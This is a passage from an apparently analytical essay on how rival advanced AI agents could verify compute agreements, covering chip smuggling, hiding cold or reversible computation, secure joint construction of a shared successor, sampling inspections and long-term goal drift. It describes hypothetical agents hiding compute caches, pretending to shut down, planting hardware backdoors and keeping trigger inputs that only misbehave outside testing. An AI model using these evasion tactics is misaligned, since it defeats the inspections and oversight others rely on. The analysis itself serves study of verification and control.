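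Smuggling gives some reason to doubt that figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. If Google's five million are a quarter of the world's total, the total is about 20 million, and the median is roughly 3% of it. That is twice the plan's estimate of the share that would be missed. But the comparison is loose, because China could declare smuggled chips if it joined the agreement, and hiding a chip from American export officials is easier than hiding it from both governments.

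Critics of the plan have mostly attacked its politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan assumes the political change it depends on, and notes that the plan's own writers see a roughly 48% chance that the agreement will collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan gives the parties no way to settle disputes short of destroying each other's computers. In the discussion below the essay, its writer adds that radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, whereas the warning of dangerous AI work might be a disputed judgement by a panel of experts.

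Whether the missing 1.5% matters depends on what people could do with it. The AI Futures Project is worried about a race, in which relative computing power matters. According to Rodriguez and Cox, a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. In the scenario, such a project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million worldwide. That argument seems reasonable as long as the open projects keep their computers. But if the deal breaks down, the plan calls for destroying the data centres built since it was made. If 1% were hidden and the two sides destroyed 90% of the rest, the hidden share would rise to about 9%.

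Scher and colleagues want nobody to train a model above a certain size, so for them the absolute amount of hidden hardware matters. On the figures above, 1.5% of today's chips is about 300,000 H100s, which could pass 10²⁴ operations in a little over two hours. A hidden stock that might be tolerable under the other agreement could therefore be disastrous under this one.

B's agreement with A is of the second kind, since one probe is enough to break it. B also lacks most of what makes a search on Earth promising. A makes its own chips, so there are no sales records to follow, and A's employees are unlikely to tip B off. A's territory is also much larger than a planet.

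### What a watt can do in the cold

B might hope to find hidden computers by their heat. The minimum heat they must produce follows from a 1961 argument by Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Antoine Bérut and colleagues came close to this limit in a 2012 experiment that used a tiny bead held by a laser as the bit. The estimates below are the report author's own arithmetic from standard physics, except where someone else is named.

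At the temperature of deep space, about 2.7 kelvin, Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase one bit is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, so one watt allows about 4 × 10²² erasures a second. The world's 20 million H100-equivalents do about 2 × 10²² operations a second. Each operation on today's chips involves a great many erasures, so one watt would not be enough to match all the AI chips on Earth, but a few kilowatts at the limit might be.

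The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and its output varies by about 0.1% over its eleven-year cycle. If A had enclosed a similar star to collect its light, and B could measure only the total power going in and the waste heat coming out, natural variation could hide a discrepancy of 10²³ watts. Human astronomers' measurements are much less precise than that. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues looked for waste heat from about 100,000 galaxies and could report only that none seemed to be turning more than 85% of its starlight into heat.

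Running this cold does require A to have a large surface for shedding heat. A machine can lose heat to space only if it is warmer than space, and a surface at 3 kelvin loses very little. To get rid of one watt, A would need about 650,000 square metres, the surface area of a sphere about 450 metres across. B would have to look for an object the size of a small asteroid that is 0.3 degrees warmer than the sky behind it.

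Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer doesn't have to erase much. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can carry out any computation in reversible steps, copy the answer, and then run the steps backwards to clear its working memory. In principle, such a machine can produce arbitrarily little heat if it runs slowly enough, apart from the heat from correcting errors. So B can't use a machine's power supply to set a firm upper limit on how much it computes, which would have been one way to find the total that saturation requires.

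A dormant machine emits even less. B couldn't treat dormancy as a sign of bad faith, because an honest agent might have reasons for it. In *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie* (2016), Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested that advanced civilisations might sleep until the universe is much colder, when each erasure would take less energy. They calculated that this could allow up to 10³⁰ times as much computing. Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting is unnecessary, because a computer can already transfer its disorder to other matter instead of to the background radiation. This is a good objection, but a machine that did so would have less heat to radiate, which would make B's search harder.

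A could also easily hide a probe launch from anyone auditing its energy use. A one-kilogram probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light carries about as much energy as a 100-kiloton bomb releases. The Sun produces that much energy in about a trillionth of a second. Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) estimates that six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send probes to every galaxy within reach.

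### Old news

B would also be judging A by old information. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a report that the far side is clear may be 100,000 years out of date when B reads it, and A could have built anything there in that time.

If B only wants time to defend its home, the delay is less serious than it sounds. Suppose A launches an attack from a distance D, its probes travel at speed v, and B can see the launch. The light takes D/c to arrive and the probes take D/v, so B's warning is

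D(1/v − 1/c).

An attack from ten light years away gives B ten years' warning if it travels at half the speed of light, but only 37 days at 99% of the speed of light. An attack at 99% from the other side of the galaxy still gives B about 1,000 years. The danger is greatest from fast probes that start nearby and from launches that B can't see.

A search is different because hidden things can move. Amodo Design had the same problem with its disks on a smaller scale. If B searches one star system after another, A can move its cache into a system that B has already cleared. To prevent this, B would first need to place inspectors in every system and have them all look at an agreed time. The inspectors would then need thousands of years to compare their results, and all of them would be in A's territory, using instruments that A might have altered.

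### Whether a small cache would matter

A well-hidden cache would be too weak to matter much to an agreement about relative power if it stayed small, but a cache that can build copies of itself can grow. A machine that starts with one watt and doubles its power every year would be using as much as the Sun produces after about 88 years. It might not become conspicuous much earlier. If B could detect only changes of at least 0.1% in a star's output, it would notice after about 78 years and have about ten years left to respond.

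Another reply is that defence may be easier than attack. Suppose A and B have declared equal resources and an attacker needs three times as much as a defender to win. A would then have to hide twice as much as it had declared, which B would probably notice. If an attacker needed only 1% more, hiding that 1% could decide the war. Nobody knows which ratio is closer to the truth for interstellar wars. Defenders have more material available, but a fast projectile is very destructive and gives little warning. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018) that settled space would be prone to catastrophic wars, partly because the distances would prevent any central authority from keeping order.

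Easy defence would protect B's home but not the region, which is empty. If defenders have the advantage, whoever reaches the region first can keep it, which makes a secret probe more valuable to A.

The most promising reply is to start monitoring before either side expands. While A and B are both confined to a small area, each might find out everything the other has. They could then agree that every new machine, and every probe, carries a monitor from each side. The reasoning is the same as in the proof that S never lets a bad course into its queue. If the list of machines is complete at the start, and no machine on the list can build another without adding it, the list stays complete however far they spread, so no one has to search the galaxy. But the argument fails if even one machine is missing from the first list or A fools even one monitor, and B may never find out.

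States on Earth could still try this, because nearly all their computers are on one planet and come from a few factories. A and B probably can't, because if they developed around different stars, each could have sent something away at any time before they met. They could still make agreements that a small cache can't violate. For example, B might not be able to rely on A's promise to keep every probe out of a region, but it could rely on a promise not to enclose any stars there, because it would see a star go dark in time to respond.

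## Building a shared successor instead of inspecting each other

Much of B's difficulty comes from arriving late. A built its machines before B could watch, so B has to search them for signs of what A might have done. Tim Freeman, who took part in early online discussions of advanced AI, suggested that A could start again in front of B. In the version that Wei Dai reported in 2009, A proves that it runs a program by letting a new machine take its place:

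1. A and B agree that the new machine will run S.
2. They build the machine together, and each monitors the whole process.
3. When both have seen that it runs S, A gives it all of A's resources and shuts down.

B doesn't have to understand A's mind or examine A's old chips, because neither will control the probes any more. B can compile S with its own compiler and watch the binary being loaded into memory. B can also inspect the new chips more easily during manufacture, when each layer is exposed until the next one covers it, because looking at the layers of a finished chip usually destroys it.

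### One machine for both agents

Dai pointed out that B could hand over its resources too. A single machine, running a program both had agreed on, would then control everything either had owned. He called the technology "secure joint construction".

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs with companies, which can cooperate by trading or merging. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of this but raises agency costs, the costs of getting managers and employees to serve the owners' interests. A company pays those costs for as long as it exists, but two merging AIs would only have to check once, while building the new AI, that it would pursue the agreed goals. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what an existing AI is running, and that a whole society of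 AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into one.

He also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves. They could all adopt the same goals if a trusted third party checked that everyone had done so. This might stop working when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain. A and B are already in that position, and joint construction is supposed to work without a third party.

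A merger could also give them a better deal. They agreed to leave the region empty because neither could trust the other inside it, but a shared machine could settle the region and use it for the benefit of both.

### Whether merging and reading code are equally powerful

Dai conjectured that agents could achieve the same cooperation by merging as by knowing each other's code. He argued that agents who could read each other's code would probably all rewrite themselves to use the same decision procedure. A group of machines running one procedure is much like a single machine with its parts in different places.

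Participants in the discussion that followed formalized this for two players. In their merger game, each player submits a joint plan for both players and a fallback for itself in case the plans differ. If the plans match, the shared machine carries them out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit the plan "both cooperate" with defection as the fallback, and each gets 3. If A submits a different plan, B defects, so A gets at most 1.

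As in Tennenholtz's result for program equilibrium, the outcomes that players can reach are the ones that give both at least their security levels, the most that each can guarantee itself:

- No equilibrium gives a player less, because it could always submit a plan that the other won't match and use a fallback that guarantees its security level.
- Any joint plan that gives both players at least that much can be an equilibrium, if each player's fallback would hold the other down to its security level.

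The two games therefore seem to allow the same outcomes, though the participants had to repair one exception. Suppose A and B want to toss a coin for the region. Agents that read code can submit the same program with a 0 or a 1 attached, and the program gives A the region if the numbers add up to an even number. As long as B picks its number at random, A can't affect the odds. In the first version of the merger game, the players could only randomise separately, so they had no shared coin. Once the joint plan can include a lottery, the outcomes are the same in both games. Dai added that the agents reading code must reveal their numbers simultaneously, or the second to choose would always win. They could solve this with cryptographic commitments like those in Brands and Chaum's timing test.

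The result supports Dai's conjecture, but both games leave out the physical problem. One assumes that the program a player shows is the program that acts, and the other assumes that the shared machine carries out the plan. Dai acknowledged that he was assuming the necessary technology existed. A and B can therefore learn from the mathematics that the two methods would achieve the same things if they worked, but not which would be easier to make work.

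### Who hands over first

Suppose A and B have built the shared machine, and it will cooperate whatever happens. If A transfers its resources first, B can keep its own and move into the region, in which case A gets 0 and B gets 5. Each would therefore rather go second. A critic of Dai's proposal compared this to two people on the phone agreeing to hang up on the count of three.

Dai's answer was to program the machine differently. If only A has transferred, it acts exactly as A would have acted. If only B has transferred, it acts as B would have. It carries out the cooperative plan only when both have transferred. If each agent would defect when acting alone, A's payoffs are:

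| | B transfers | B keeps its resources |
|---|---|---|
| A transfers | 3 | 1 |
| A keeps its resources | 1 | 1 |

A never loses by transferring, and it gains if B does the same. B is in the same position, so the order no longer matters. This is a good solution to the problem as stated, but it doesn't force anyone to transfer, because neither gains by going ahead alone if each expects the other to hold back. The incentive is still fairly strong. If transferring lowered A's payoff by 0.1, perhaps because the machine might have a fault, transferring would still be worthwhile as long as A thought there was at least a 5% chance that B would transfer.

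The rule is hard to follow in practice. To act exactly as A would, the machine needs a copy of A's mind or something close to it. B is watching everything that goes into the machine, so A would have to reveal its plans and weaknesses to a rival before the deal was complete. A could supply a short list of instructions instead, but then the machine would serve A less well than A could serve itself. B might also destroy the machine just after A had put everything into it and shut down. A could guard against this by leaving a backup running until B had transferred, but B would then have to make sure that the backup shut down too.

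Another suggestion was for each side to hand over its resources gradually, a thousandth at a time, so that neither is ever ahead by more than 0.1%. But whoever makes the last transfer gains nothing by making it. If both sides foresee this, there is no reason to make the second-to-last transfer either, and so on back to the first. Some things also can't be divided, such as a treaty that one side has with a third party. Dai's rule avoids these problems, provided the machine can tell when a transfer is complete.

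### What the original agents could keep back

B can watch every part go into the new machine, but this doesn't show that A has handed over everything else. A might leave a hidden cache running, secretly build a second successor that serves only A, or pretend to shut down. Joint construction therefore doesn't establish the fifth claim, that nothing else under A's control acts against the agreement.

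In a later discussion, a defender of joint successors replied that the original agents wouldn't even need to shut down, because the shared machine would outcompete them. This argument has some merit. Suppose A and B control 50 units of resources each, and A holds back 5 from the merger. The shared machine then has 95 units, 19 times A's cache. Under mutual inspection, A would still control all 50 units and could use them against B's 50. A merger therefore makes a small cache much less useful in a war, unless attack is far easier than defence.

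However, A could use the cache without fighting. It would still benefit from the shared machine, which serves both agents' goals, and the cache would add a little extra for A's goals alone. To deter this, the agents could program the machine to stop serving A if it ever found such a cache, but B would then have a reason to plant a false one.

The critic in the same discussion thought the successor only moved the problem, since A and B would have to trust it instead of each other. The defender answered that they would at least be watching it on neutral ground, where neither controlled the surroundings or had to let a rival into its own territory. That seems right about the machine itself, but less so about what the agents do elsewhere. The defender also cited the United Nations as a joint body that rival states created, and the critic objected that it can't enforce its decisions. Its members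 kept their armies, so it resembles a merger in which hardly anyone made the transfer.

### Tools, materials and inherited machines

The shared machine is only as trustworthy as the equipment that makes it. If A supplies the chip factory, the factory could add a hardware Trojan to every chip, much as Thompson's compiler added a backdoor to login. A and B could respond as programmers do when they bootstrap a compiler, by starting with simple tools that both can check and working up to a chip factory. This could take a long time, but both would know how every tool was made.

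Each agent can bring its own instruments to watch the work, so neither has to rely on the other's. If A is much more capable, B might still watch A do something harmful without recognising it. The shared design might also contain a flaw that only A understands, such as a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe. B should therefore insist on proofs and jointly generated random numbers, as it would for S.

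The equipment the shared machine inherits is a bigger problem. It includes factories, engines and probes that A built alone. If the probes' chips contain Trojans, some probes may still follow A's old plans after the shared machine takes command. Joint construction makes the shared machine trustworthy, but not the equipment A hands over. The shared machine could treat that equipment as raw material, since metal and energy can't carry a backdoor, and rebuild it with its own tools, but it would be weak while it did so. If A's territory is light years across, the shared machine would also have to send its own machines there and rely on A's equipment to obey it in the meantime.

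### Agreeing on a design

Even if A and B could build any machine they liked, they would still have to agree on what it should do. Dai suggested a machine that maximises a weighted average of what each of them wants, but he soon found cases where this fails.

In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), one AI wants at least 60% of the accessible universe made into paperclips, and another wants at least 60% made into staples. They can't both succeed, and both could fail if they went to war. Suppose a merged AI would have an 80% chance of success if it tried for paperclips and a 79% chance if it tried for staples. If it weighted the two goals equally, it would always choose paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. Both might agree to a machine that tossed a coin and pursued the winner's goal, which would give each a chance of about 40%. But in standard decision theory,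 a coin toss between two options is never better than the better option, so the two rational AIs would agree only to a successor that is irrational under that theory.

Dai's second example is about beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe. Each attempt to open it costs a dollar, which is worth 2 units to them, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from its own attempt, which is more than the 2 it would spend. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, so it would expect only 1.35 from an attempt and leave the safe alone. Both original AIs would think this a mistake, so they wouldn't merge.

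The first example has a fairly simple repair. The agents can agree on the odds, let the machine toss the coin, and have it maximise whichever goal wins. The toss has to come after the handover, because an agent that lost while still holding its resources would back out of the deal. This doesn't help with situations that nobody foresaw. A and B might want the machine to treat them fairly whatever happened, and a fixed weighting of their two goals can't express that.

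Dai accepted that his proposal left bargaining as hard as before. He said he was trying to do without courts, which enforce agreements, and was treating the search for terms as a separate problem. Separating the two is reasonable, because mutual inspection doesn't provide terms either. But a full merger gives A and B much more to agree on, because it covers everything they will ever do, while their original bargain was about one region.

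The parties could build something smaller than a shared successor, such as an AI that enforces an agreement between them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a report on whether advanced AI could make institutions last for millions of years, suggests that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give them enough military power to enforce it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a jointly designed AI enforces a treaty between the United States and China. The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence that such an AI would work.

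For A and B, the smaller version could be a guard that sits in the region and destroys any probe that either of them sends. They would only have to give the guard enough weapons to defeat whatever could reach it, including anything from a hidden cache. They could keep their separate goals and the rest of what they own. If defence is easier than attack, the guard might need only a modest number of weapons. Otherwise, it might have to be nearly as powerful as A and B themselves, and building it would be close to a full merger.

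### Checking a sample of the parts

A machine of either kind could have trillions of parts, so A and B might want to inspect a random sample instead of all of them. If A has altered one part in 10,000, the chance that n random checks all miss is 0.9999ⁿ, so B would need about 46,000 checks for a 99% chance of finding an altered part. About 6,900 checks give an even chance, which is enough to deter A with the usual payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. On a chip with a billion transistors, 46,000 checks would cover less than 0.005% of them.

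But A has no reason to alter as many as one in 10,000 transistors, which would be 100,000 on that chip. If one altered transistor is enough, B's chance of finding it equals the share of the chip that B checks, so B would have to check 990 million transistors for a 99% chance.

Dai raised another objection when somebody proposed that AIs could keep each other honest with random inspections. Pieces of code or hardware that look harmless separately can form a backdoor together, so an inspector has to see the whole system. Suppose a backdoor consists of ten such pieces, and B can recognise it only after seeing all ten. If B checks 90% of the parts, the chance that it sees every piece is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Even then, B might not notice how the pieces fit together.

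This objection applies fully only if B has no agreed design to compare the parts with. If B has one, any piece that doesn't belong will fail to match it, however innocent the piece looks. The pieces could still be in the design itself, and sampling wouldn't detect them because every part would match. Somebody replied to Dai that engineers could design hardware with a proof that it can't become part of a backdoor in any larger system. Dai thought this might be possible but would probably have drawbacks, such as slower machines. He added that many governments worry about backdoors in their computers, and that if the problem were easy, somebody would probably have solved it. When he wrote, Freeman's method was the only workable one he had seen.

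### Equipment that two rivals both trusted

Nuclear inspectors have had a small version of this problem with their measuring equipment. The essay *If you can't trust then verify* cites decades of nuclear agreements with Russia as proof that enemies can make deals if they assume distrust from the start.

Suppose an inspector needs to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. A radiation detector can help, but a full measurement would reveal secrets about the warhead's design, so the device has to process the measurement internally and show only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The host worries that the device might secretly record the details, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green for an empty box. Both need to trust the same device, much as A and B would both have to trust the guard.

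One remedy is for the host to supply several identical units, say ten. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine apart. Those nine contain no secrets because they have never been near a warhead. If the host rigged one unit, the inspector has a 10% chance of picking it for the measurement. If the host rigged two or more, at least one will be among the nine.

This is much stronger than sampling the parts of one machine, because B can examine every part of the units it takes apart. A and B could make 500 copies of the guard, choose one by a joint coin toss, and dismantle the rest. A's chance of getting a single altered copy through would be 1 in 500, about the risk B could accept in the earlier example, where it would lose 1,000 if betrayed. This would be expensive, but probably cheaper than a war. These odds hold only if taking a copy apart always reveals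 the change. If B's microscopes can't see a certain kind of alteration, A could make it in all 500 copies without B noticing.

Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser (2019) tried another remedy, which they called "vintage electronics". They built a prototype inspection device around the 6502, an old processor that enthusiasts have mapped from photographs. The chip's features are about eight micrometres wide, which makes it much easier to inspect than a modern one. Its age matters just as much, because nobody expected these chips to go into a warhead detector when they were made, so it is unlikely that anyone hid a switch in them for that purpose. Wheeler relies on the same reasoning when he advises testing a suspect compiler with one that predates it.

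A and B have no shared history from which to buy old chips. Each could use equipment that it made before it knew the other existed, but that would assure only its owner that the other side hadn't tampered with it. They could still copy the 6502's simplicity. A guard's rule for deciding whether something has entered the region might fit on a very basic chip, although the guard's sensors and weapons would have to be far more advanced. Unlike a warhead detector, which works for a few minutes while both sides watch, the guard would have to work for ages, perhaps with nobody nearby.

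### Whether the machine stays as built

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are optimistic about how long such a machine could last. Preserving information is the easiest part. If a machine keeps several copies of its program and regularly replaces any copy that disagrees with the majority, the chance of a lasting error falls exponentially with the number of copies.

As a rough example, suppose a program has a million bits, each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and the machine compares its copies once a year. Over a billion years, three copies would leave about 3,000 uncorrected errors. With five copies, the chance of even one uncorrected error would be about 1%, and with seven it would be about 1 in 30 million. More efficient error-correcting codes need less storage, and majority voting works for calculations too. If the copies were kept in many places, the others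 would also survive an earthquake or an asteroid that destroyed one of them.

As with majority voting among processors, this works only against independent errors. If a program has a backdoor, seven copies of it will preserve the backdoor.

Error correction also can't prevent changes that come from correct processing. A machine that has to act in the world must learn about it, and if its goals aren't cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking, learning might gradually change them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several precautions against this drift:

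- Frequently reset AI systems to a state that others have thoroughly tested.
- Have systems that need long experience work under supervisors that have learned less and so have had less chance to drift.
- For an important decision, start several fresh copies of the original system, give them the evidence in different orders, and compare their conclusions.
- Test systems in simulated crises, including ones that they can't tell from real events.

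An institution that feared drift enough could also avoid new philosophical ideas or stop technological progress altogether. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but they admit having no argument that rules out every source of it.

Testing can't rule out that a system will recognise certain inputs its testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, and misbehave only when it sees them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest extra supervision whenever such an input appears, or tools that can read the system's internal reasoning. They are mostly concerned with an institution whose founders all want it to stay the same. The problem matters particularly to A and B because A might want the shared machine to drift in A's direction, and might have kept the input that triggers the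 drift. If the machine and its supervisors share a flawed design, the same input could corrupt them all.

Their argument that outsiders couldn't overthrow the institution also assumes that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. A full merger of A and B could perhaps achieve that, if neither had kept much back. The main exception they give to the argument is an alien civilisation, which might be just as powerful. A guard in the region would have two such neighbours, and both would know exactly how it worked.

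Physical repair is also a problem, because chips wear out and after a few centuries the machine may contain none of the parts that A and B watched being made. If A and B have shut down by then, only the machine itself can inspect the replacements. Suppose it replaces all its parts every 100 years, and each round has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a fault that nothing later corrects. The risk of such a fault would be about 1% over a million years, but over a billion years it would be almost certain. Several machines that check one another can greatly reduce the risk in each round, as long as they don't all accept the same bad part.

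The machine might also try to improve its own program, but Löb's theorem makes this difficult. Suppose the machine acts only when it can prove that an action keeps the agreement, and its proposed successor would follow the same rule using the same formal system. One way to approve the successor in advance would be to prove that any action the system proves safe is in fact safe. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. The machine could accept a successor that uses a weaker system, but after many upgrades the system might be too weak to prove much. Researchers have found partial ways around this problem but have not agreed on a complete solution.

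A and B can avoid most of this trouble by making one small part of the machine unchangeable. The guard could improve its sensors and planning freely, provided every command to its weapons passed through a short program that it wasn't allowed to change. To approve an upgrade, it would only have to prove that the new code couldn't bypass that program, without relying on the new code's reasoning. But a program that never changes can go out of date, as in the example of the drifting stars. If the guard can update that program, somebody has to decide which updates to allow.

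If the shared machine were only a guard, A and B could keep that decision themselves, because both would still exist. They could require both their signatures on every update and send inspectors to watch each repair. Neither could then change the guard alone, but either could block a repair the guard needed, and an agent that wanted the region might refuse to sign until the guard broke down. After a full merger, A and B would no longer exist separately, so the shared machine would have to judge its own repairs and updates, using only what they had thought to build into it.
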